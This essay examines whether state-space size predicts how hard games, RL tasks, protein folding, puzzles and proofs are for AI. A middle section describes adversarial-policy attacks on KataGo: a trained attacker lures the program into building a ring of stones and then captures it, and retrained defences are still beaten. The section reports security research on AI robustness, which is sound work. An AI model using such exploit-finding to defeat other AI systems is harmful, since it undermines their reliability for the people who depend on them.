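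It is debatable whether the thirteen years before a program won at Arimaa show that the game was hard for computers. A handful of hobbyists worked on Arimaa programs, while chess programs received decades of effort. Arimaa's human experts were also a small group who had played for a few years, so the program Sharp had weaker opponents to beat.

In 2002 Christian Freeling offered €1,000 for a program that could win even one game in ten against him at Havannah within a decade, on a board of 271 cells. Players of Havannah try to build a ring, a bridge or a fork out of connected stones. He lost the bet in 2012 to programs that used a kind of Monte Carlo search developed four years after his offer. One win in ten is well short of superhuman play, so Havannah belongs among the failed forecasts and not in the table of dates.

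### Stratego

Stratego is the most recent large test of a forecast based on size. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and then tries to capture the other's flag. A player usually learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022), by Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues at DeepMind, calls the game's size "off the chart" compared with chess, Go and poker. It gives the size of the game tree as 10⁵³⁵, which is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go.

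DeepMind also concluded from this number that the game tree was too large for a program to use Monte Carlo tree search at all. The technical paper gives a better reason, which is the number of hidden arrangements. Existing search methods for hidden information had to keep track of every possibility. A poker player has to consider about a thousand possible hands for an opponent, while a Stratego player faces about 10³³ possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces, or 10⁶⁶ for both sides together.

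DeepMind's program, DeepNash, therefore chose its moves without looking ahead and relied entirely on what it had learned from self-play. Ordinary self-play has trouble with games of bluff. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, and they keep switching instead of settling on the right answer, which is to choose at random. DeepNash's training method penalised each player for straying from a reference strategy. With this penalty, the game has a single resting point, and learning can reach it. The method then made that point the new reference and repeated the process. The successive resting points approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

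DeepNash played well, though not at a superhuman level. It won more than 97% of its games against older programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, winning 42 and ranking third among all players. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected it to do very well at the human world championship.

Three years later, a much smaller academic project went further. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. He earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship,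 Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Training the Stratego program cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the earlier industrial work cost millions, for a game of exactly the same size. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program practiced by playing 163 million games against itself. A custom simulator kept the cost of these games low by handling millions of positions per second. The learning method was also more efficient: it made large changes with a strong penalty early in training, and smaller changes with a weaker penalty later.

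Ataraxos also looks ahead, although DeepMind had thought the game was too large for that. A second network, the belief network, learns from self-play to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves under each one, and shifts towards the moves that turned out best. This procedure differs from the tree search that DeepMind had rejected, so DeepMind may well have been right about the methods of 2022.

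But looking ahead takes only a sample of plausible arrangements, so their number was never the real obstacle. Most of the 10³³ arrangements are very unlikely, because competent players put the flag at the back, usually behind bombs, and a piece that has moved can't be a bomb or a flag. The belief network estimates how likely each arrangement is, which the count doesn't reflect.

Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, has about 10¹² possible arrangements, compared with about 10³³ in the full game. Yet no program had outplayed the best humans at Barrage until Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to it and won all four 50-game series against three of the top four players. If size had been holding programs back, they should have beaten the best humans at the smaller game much earlier.

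### How hard people tried

Levy said he was wrong about Go because he had failed to foresee that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would decide to work on it. His explanation illustrates the main difficulty in interpreting these dates. Humans may keep beating programs at a game because it is hard or because few people have worked on it, and the year of the first program's win doesn't show which.

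Some games received far more effort than others. IBM's team worked on Deep Blue for eight years and designed its own chips. Stratego had a well-funded attempt that fell short and a cheap one that succeeded, so funding can't fully explain the timing either. Methods and hardware improve for everybody, and programs can quickly overtake the best humans at a neglected game once somebody applies techniques developed elsewhere.

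Generals.io looks like such a case. It is an online war game on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Players move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained from scratch in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public ladder. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid needed recordings of expert games and hand-designed extra rewards to reach the top 25.

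Size did cause Straka and colleagues one problem, because a program that moves at random on a full map almost never finds the enemy's base and so has almost no wins to learn from. They started with the bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. The problem came from the distance to the first reward, which they could shorten during training without changing the full game they wanted the program to learn.

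Both causes may help explain why programs haven't beaten the best humans at bridge. In 1998 the program GIB came twelfth out of 35 in a contest of card play against some of the world's best players, and in 2022 NooK beat champions at a restricted form of card play. Bidding is harder because partners use bids as a code, which they have to explain to their opponents. A program that invents its own bidding conventions in self-play won't necessarily interpret a human partner's bids correctly.

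### Holes in superhuman Go programs

The size of Go did matter in one respect. KataGo is a free Go program, started by the David Wu who won the Arimaa prize, and it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker isn't good at Go, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

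The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that hardly searched. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games. Human experts could learn the trick too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. The original attacker won 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network with almost no search, and none of 400 when the network examined 600 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker could beat the updated networks too. It used the same kind of ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

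In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A program that learns by playing itself trains only on the positions that its own play leads to. Competent players seldom build such rings, so KataGo got little practice with them. Nobody can check the remaining positions one by one, because Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. Go programs were called "superhuman" because they beat professionals in ordinary games, which didn't test how the programs would play in positions that no professional would aim for.

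The space is too large to rule out holes by testing every position, but its size doesn't explain why this hole is so hard to close. If the number of untested positions were the whole problem, we would expect new attackers to find many unrelated weaknesses. Instead, most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were new versions of the same ring.

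## What predicts the cost of training a game-playing system

The year in which programs overtook people at a game depends partly on who was working on it. The computing or practice needed for training is easier to compare, because a researcher can run the same learning algorithm on many games and record how much it needs to reach a fixed standard. Among versions of one game, those with larger state spaces usually need more training, but the differences in size are much greater than the differences in the training needed. State-space size is a weak guide when comparing different games.

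### Hex on seven sizes of board

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks at different stages of training, had them play each other and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

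The minimum compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one cell. From 3×3 to 9×9, that is a factor of 7⁶, or roughly 10⁵. An *n*×*n* board has at most 3^(*n*²) positions, and this limit grows over the same range by a factor of 3⁷², or about 10³⁴. Larger boards always took more compute to learn, but the growth in the number of possible positions overstates the increase by about 29 orders of magnitude.

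A fixed power of the number of positions also predicts training compute poorly. Going from a 3×3 board to 4×4 multiplies the upper limit on positions by 2,187 and the compute by seven, which suggests that compute grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of positions. At that rate, going from 8×8 to 9×9 should multiply compute by about 113, but the fitted increase is still sevenfold. The board's side length is a better predictor, and like the number of dials on Simon's safe, it is known in advance.

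Jones could also forecast the training compute needed for larger boards from results on smaller ones, and the forecasts improved quickly as more small boards were included. The dates on which Hex boards were solved did not follow such a regular pattern. Jones cautions that the smooth trend in compute may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

Perfect play is also a much higher standard than beating people. If the sevenfold rule held up to 19×19, far beyond the boards Jones tested, perfect play there would take about 280 million times as much training compute as on 9×9. The fastest 9×9 network trained in just under three hours on one graphics card, so a 19×19 network would need nearly 100,000 years on the same card. Polygames beat strong human players on 19×19 around 2020.

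Jones also found that a network with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two games in three. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers, with the quantity proportional to its computing, and the player with the highest number won. Training may therefore resemble a blind search that draws strategies from a pool and keeps the best, although Jones says the agreement could be a coincidence. Even if training does work this way, the pool can't contain all possible strategies, because good ones would then be too rare to find in three hours.

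### When size does set the cost

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its sample complexity is the number of actions it must take before it has at least an even chance of having found the best possible behaviour. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves how large this number can get in a task without randomness.

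If the task lasts *T* turns and offers *A* actions at each turn, there are *A*^*T* possible sequences. Trying half of them in random order gives an even chance of finding the best one and takes about *T* × *A*^*T* / 2 actions. For any learning algorithm, there is also some task on which it needs nearly that many. The proof uses a task in which exactly one sequence earns a reward. The others earn nothing, so each failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried.

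The theorem rules out a guarantee that reinforcement learning will need little training on every large task, but it gives a very poor estimate of the training needed for ordinary ones. For the first 50 turns of the Atari game Freeway, with three choices per turn, learning could take about 10²⁵ actions in the worst case, but two standard algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### Random play as a guide

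To find out what does predict the cost, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 tasks with every state and reward listed. The tasks are 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from a set of video games called Procgen, and 33 grid worlds, in which a character moves between rooms and picks up objects. Each task has between a few dozen and tens of millions of states. The researchers ran two widely used algorithms on each task for up to five million actions. PPO learns how likely it should be to take each action, while DQN learns to estimate the total reward each action will lead to. PPO found the best behaviour in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

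In 104 of these 155 tasks, the action that gives the best average result when all later actions are random is also the best action under perfect play. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It uses the same idea as the Monte Carlo programs that improved computer Go after 2006. At each turn, GORP does the following:

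1. List every possible sequence of the next *k* actions.
2. Try each sequence *m* times, finishing each attempt with random actions.
3. Average the total reward that each sequence earned.
4. Fix the first action of the best sequence and go on to the next turn.

GORP tests *A*^*k* sequences at each of *T* turns, with *m* attempts per sequence and *T* actions per attempt, so it takes *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m* actions in total. This equals *T*² × *A*^(*k* + log *m*), with the logarithm taken to base *A*. The effective horizon, *H*, is the smallest value of *k* + log *m* that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour. Roughly, *H* is the number of turns ahead that a program would have to search exhaustively, with the work of the random attempts converted into extra turns.

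A small example shows why rewards matter so much. Suppose a task has ten turns with three possible actions per turn, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete sequences.

If only one sequence earns a reward, random play after the correct first action will complete it once in 3⁹ = 19,683 attempts on average. GORP needs attempts on that order just to identify the correct first action. The effective horizon is therefore about 1 + 9 = 10, the full length of the task. By the worst-case theorem, even the best algorithm may need about 295,000 actions.

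Now suppose each correct action earns a point until the first mistake. An attempt earns at least one point if its first action is correct and none otherwise, so trying each first action once is enough to find the correct one. The effective horizon is 1, and GORP solves the task in 10² × 3 = 300 actions. The two versions have the same states, actions and length, so a formula that uses only those numbers gives both the same difficulty.

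GORP compares total points, so it matters whether a partly correct attempt earns more than a wholly wrong one, but not whether the points are delayed until the end.

### How well the measures did

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four older measures. The state-count formula multiplies the number of states, actions and turns. The result is the most training a program would need if it systematically sought out actions it hadn't tried. The covering length is the number of attempts random play needs to try every action in every state. The planning window is the number of turns a program must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. In the table, "typical error" is the median factor by which an estimate differed from the amount of training PPO actually needed.

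| Measure | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| State count | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The effective horizon ranked the tasks far better than the state count did. It ranked them about as well as running DQN and predicting the number of actions PPO would need from the number DQN needed, which gave a correlation of 0.77. But the state count's estimates were slightly closer to the actual number of actions. In this collection, size was thus a decent guide to roughly how many actions training took, but a poor guide to which tasks took more. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to PPO and DQN exploring at random, while the state-count formula describes systematic exploration.

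The correlations cover only the tasks that each algorithm solved. A separate test evaluated how well each measure predicted whether an algorithm would solve a task within five million actions. For PPO, predictions based on the effective horizon were correct for 86% of tasks and those based on the state count for 67%, while always guessing "solved" would have been correct for 61%. The effective horizon's advantage was smaller for DQN, where the three figures were 86%, 77% and 75%.

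A task with few states can be much harder to learn than one with many. One level of the Procgen game FruitBot has 379 states and an estimated effective horizon of 24.1, while a level of Jumper has 829,000 states and an estimated effective horizon of 1.3. Both offer nine actions at each step. By the GORP formula, learning the Jumper level should take about 7,000 actions and the FruitBot level about 10²⁶. However, a systematic explorer could learn the FruitBot level in at most 379 × 9 × 40 = 136,440 actions. A small state space therefore guarantees fast learning only for an algorithm that keeps track of what it has tried.

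The number of states was a better predictor within a single game, as it had been in Hex. When Laidlaw and colleagues lengthened Breakout from 10 turns to 70, the number of states rose from 238 to 78,300 and the estimated effective horizon rose from 4.1 to 48.5, and neither fell at any length in between. In Freeway, however, the 200-turn version has four times as many states as the 100-turn version but a much lower estimated effective horizon, 30.3 against 55.4.

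### What the effective horizon misses

The effective horizon can greatly overestimate how much training a learner needs when it can reuse a skill. For the first 30 turns of Pong, it implies that learning takes about 5 billion actions. GORP took more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learned to hit the ball once and then applied the skill in every round, whereas GORP has to work out each turn separately. The effective horizon takes helpful rewards into account, but not similarities between states.

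It is also hard to use for forecasting, because calculating it exactly requires a complete list of states and rewards, which nobody can make for chess or Go. GORP can run on larger games, which gives an indirect check. On seven full-length Atari games, it outperformed both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in another three.

A more direct test is to change the rewards and keep the states the same. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with small extra rewards for approaching the goal, picking up objects or opening doors. The extra rewards don't change the state count, so it can't predict their effect. The change in the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in the amount of training PPO needed, and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. Most of the actual changes were small, and for PPO a forecast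 of no change was typically off by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.4 for the effective horizon's forecast. These results support the effective horizon less strongly than the main comparison does.

Training on larger games still fits the general idea. Straka and colleagues began training their Generals.io program with the bases close together, which gave it early wins to learn from, much as extra rewards help in a grid world.

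### Adding chance

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which is unreliable when the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added randomness to the BRIDGE tasks by giving each turn a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 tasks.

Their replacement, SQIRL, also explores by acting at random, but it trains a neural network on the results to estimate the value of an action in a state it has never visited. It then works backwards through at most five turns to improve those estimates. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and it solved no task that both of the others failed.

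The number of actions SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed and 0.56 with the number DQN needed. The correlation between PPO and DQN was only 0.48. This suggests that the standard algorithms succeed for much the same reasons as SQIRL, although these correlations compare measured numbers of actions and don't test a formula against them. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL separately for each task, and they present it as a tool for understanding the other algorithms, not as a competing algorithm.

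The mathematical limit on how much training SQIRL needs is proportional to the number of states if the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state. If the learner generalises from one state to another, the limit depends instead on a measure of how flexible its estimates are.

### AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on each game with almost identical settings. Each training step adjusted the network on 4,096 positions. The table compares how much training AlphaZero needed in each game to overtake a strong existing program.

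| Game | Game tree | Training steps | Hours | Program overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 300,000 | 4 | Stockfish |
| Shogi | 10²²⁶ | 110,000 | 2 | Elmo |
| Go | 10³⁶⁰ | 74,000 | 30 | AlphaGo Lee |

The larger the game, the fewer training steps the system needed to overtake its opponent. But the three opponents weren't equally strong for their games, and a weaker opponent takes fewer steps to overtake, so this order doesn't show that larger games are easier. Stockfish and Elmo were world champions among programs, while stronger Go programs had already surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol.

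The order of the games also differs between papers. A year earlier, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported 165,000 steps and 8 hours for Go. That step count would put Go between shogi and chess.

Training time tracks state-space size a little more closely, since Go took by far the longest. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, say that the training needed depends on a game's "style and complexity", and report about 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go. But all three runs lasted 700,000 steps, so these times show how long a step took in each game, not how many steps the game required. Go took longer partly because each move took longer to compute. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero simulated 800 continuations before every move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess,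 80 in shogi and 200 in Go.

Go also suits the kind of network AlphaZero uses. Silver and colleagues point out that a group of stones follows the same rules wherever it stands, and the network applies the same pattern detectors all over the board. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can affect a square on the far side of the board. The network can therefore reuse more of what it learns in Go than in chess, even though Go has more positions.

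### Which positions come up

Self-play visits some positions much more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero programs for Connect Four, Pentago, checkers and Oware (also called awari). They found that the frequency of the *n*th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. Much of this pattern arises because every game starts from the same position and then branches, so most late positions appear rarely.

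If the pattern held for all 4.5 trillion positions of Connect Four with α = 1, the million most common would make up about half of the positions seen in training. With α = 0.8 they would make up about 4%, which is still about 200,000 times their share of all positions. Adding more rare positions to a game would therefore change what the learner sees much less than the larger count suggests.

In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones. A conventional search program would find the common positions harder, because they come early in the game and have more play ahead of them. How often the networks had practiced a position mattered more than how much search it would require.

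The structure of the game also affected whether larger networks helped. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength rose steadily with network size. In checkers and Oware, it rose at first and then fell. The number of positions doesn't explain the difference, since Oware has fewer than Connect Four and checkers has far more than either. Neumann and Gros attribute it to how the games end. Checkers and Oware lose pieces during play, so many different games reach the same few late positions, which then become some of the most common in training. The larger networks were more accurate on these positions and less accurate on the more important early ones. Captures therefore seem to have made it harder to benefit from a larger network, even though they had made both games easier to solve.

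## Size arguments outside games: proteins, conversation, puzzles and proofs

The rules of a game define what counts as a position, but outside games someone has to choose what to count, and that choice can matter more than the count itself. People have inferred difficulty from large numbers in biology, language, logic and mathematics, and we can now check those inferences against later results.

### How a protein folds, and how to predict the result

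A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Yet proteins fold within seconds, which leaves time to try perhaps 10⁸ of them. Biologists call this mismatch Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal himself concluded from it that proteins don't search at random. He suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable structures, which then guide the folding of the rest.

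Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated in *Levinthal's paradox* (1992) how little guidance a protein needs to fold. In a chain of 100 bonds, where each bond has three equally likely positions and one is correct, the chance that all 100 are correct at once is 1 in 3¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10¹³ arrangements a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years.

Now suppose a wrong position has slightly more energy than the correct one, by about twice the typical energy of thermal motion. Each wrong position is then *e*², or about 7.4, times less likely than the correct one. A bond is correct 7.4/(7.4 + 1 + 1) = 79% of the time, and the chance that all 100 are correct rises to about 1 in 25 billion. Bonds can turn billions of times a second, so the chain reaches the correct arrangement in about a second, even though it still has 3¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

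Length still matters in this model. With 300 bonds and the same bias, the chance drops to about 1 in 10³¹, so long proteins must get more help than this bias provides. Measured folding speeds suggest where some of that help comes from. Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker reported in 1998 that, among small proteins that fold as a single unit, length had no significant relationship with speed. Proteins folded faster when the parts that touch in the final shape were close together along the chain.

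Predicting the final shape from the list of amino acids is a separate problem, and a computer can solve it without imitating the folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. It learned from known structures, and it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably near each other in the final shape.

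The number of known related sequences was a useful guide to how hard a protein's structure was to predict. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improved little beyond about 100. Anyone can look up that number before making a prediction. But AlphaFold's success doesn't explain how a chain folds in a second, and the calculation by Zwanzig and colleagues doesn't predict any particular shape.

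The creationist argument is about a different problem again, how useful proteins arise in the first place. Gyges answers the argument with the example of the proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% similar. Assembling the green one from scratch would be extremely improbable, but evolution only had to modify a protein that already worked.

### Learning to converse

Iris van Rooij and colleagues say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that they have proved that no practical amount of computing could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They put the number of possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation at about 10²⁷⁰, roughly what 900 successive two-way choices would give.

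Gyges treats this count as the core of their case and replies that almost all of those situations are nonsense that no speaker would produce. That is a good answer to the count, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out what it does assume:

- The learner can draw examples from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviour.
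- It has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than random choice would. The margin can be small, and it can shrink as situations get longer, so long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of their length.
- The learner may fail most of the time. Its chance of finding such a program only has to meet the same lenient standard.
- The distribution can be any that an efficient program could generate.

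The proof uses a problem that computer scientists have strong reasons to think is intractable. Given strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, the problem is to decide whether some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A learner that met the conditions above for every distribution could solve this problem, because one could run it and check whether its program beat guessing. So no efficient learner of that kind exists unless the problem is easier than computer scientists think.

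The first three assumptions make the learner's task easier, which makes the theorem look very strong. Guerzhoy objects to the last assumption. The distribution describes what people do in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be anything a computer can efficiently generate, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The theorem shows that no learner can handle every such distribution, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is among the hard ones.

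Guerzhoy also points out that one could replace "human-like intelligence" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard image collection, without changing the mathematics. Computers have been recognising those pictures since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell whether an image is brighter than average grey.

One could try to repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, so some part of human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts the premise, because human working memory is small and people usually write down intermediate steps, which would make the examples easier to learn from. Pointing to an unlearnable part of human behaviour, such as messages scrambled with a secret random key, doesn't help unless learning that part matters. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable either.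 Proving that would also require a precise description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

Language models had meanwhile become good at conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues would call such a system a decoy, and five minutes of chat is a narrow test of human cognition. The theorem concerns how the work grows as situations get longer without limit, so no such test could refute it, and it can't be used to predict how well a program will do in a fifteen-minute conversation.

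### Logic puzzles

State-space size predicted difficulty well in a study of logic grid puzzles. In these puzzles, the people in a row of houses each have a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and a list of clues determines who has what. With *N* houses and *M* attributes, there are (*N*!)^*M* ways to fill in the grid. The smallest puzzles that Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated for *ZebraLogic* have four candidate solutions, and the largest have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that four models of the time solved.

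| Candidate solutions | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁰ or more | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Every model did worse in each successive group of larger puzzles. But even weak results on the largest puzzles were far better than random guessing. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 7% of the largest ones at least once. With 128 random guesses, the chance of solving a given puzzle that size is less than one in 100 million.

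Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by running an automated solver, Z3, and counting how often it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no such conflicts can usually be solved by a series of deductions without backtracking, however many candidate solutions it has. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the amount of reasoning levelled off. Larger grids also tend to need longer deductions, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall in accuracy is due to the number of candidates.

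Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity", and found that larger models did little to reduce it while longer reasoning helped a lot. In July 2025 Alibaba reported that a version of its Qwen3 model solved 95% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. The largest puzzles make up a fifth of the collection, so even if all of the model's errors were on those, it solved at least three-quarters of them, compared with 42.5% for o1. Puzzle size predicted which puzzles would be harder, but not how large a puzzle models would be able to solve a few months later.

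Comparing different kinds of puzzle is harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

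Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made its first illegal move after about four. Both the number of moves and the number of positions wrongly predict that the Tower of Hanoi is harder for the model. Five discs can stand on three pegs in 3⁵ = 243 ways, while six people and a boat can be on two banks in at most 2⁷ = 128 ways.

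Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs during training, because the web has few examples. They therefore used size only to compare versions of the same puzzle. Accuracy eventually fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and they took this "collapse" as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that much of the collapse came from the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the original study marked models as wrong for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move, and some stopped early, saying the list was getting too long. Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. Several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too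 few trials for a precise success rate.

Including the impossible puzzles was plainly a mistake, but it doesn't affect the three-pair result. The output limit explains less than Lawsen hoped. By Lawsen's own estimate, it allowed for 12 or 13 discs, and most models failed before nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made actual errors, typically around move 100 of the ten-disc puzzle, and giving it the algorithm didn't help. The difficulty seems to be carrying out a long procedure without a slip. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 in a row correctly, even if no step requires thought.

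If slips are the problem, checking each step should fix it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had copies of a cheap model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Simon's second watchmaker succeeded for the same reason, by finishing small pieces that a later interruption couldn't ruin.

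### Mathematical proofs

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council and blamed much of the field's poor record on a "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities. Theorem proving is an extreme case, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand symbols, and a proof can be any length.

In 2026 AI nevertheless settled many of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were settled in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. djbinder recalls that people had mocked such models only a few years earlier because they couldn't reliably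 multiply.

The models produced their results with modest amounts of search. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. About 63% of the results settle the problem completely, and another 27% settle special cases.

Many of these problems must have been relatively easy, since OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026 and chosen for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. But every problem on both lists has infinitely many possible proofs, so the number of possible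 proofs can't explain why some problems were solved and others weren't.

Mathematicians' accounts of the solutions suggest a better explanation, that techniques carry over from one problem to another. OpenAI's first famous result, in May 2026, was a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within days people had solved other important problems with related techniques. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in two of the October solutions, to problems that he wrote "could not be farther apart".

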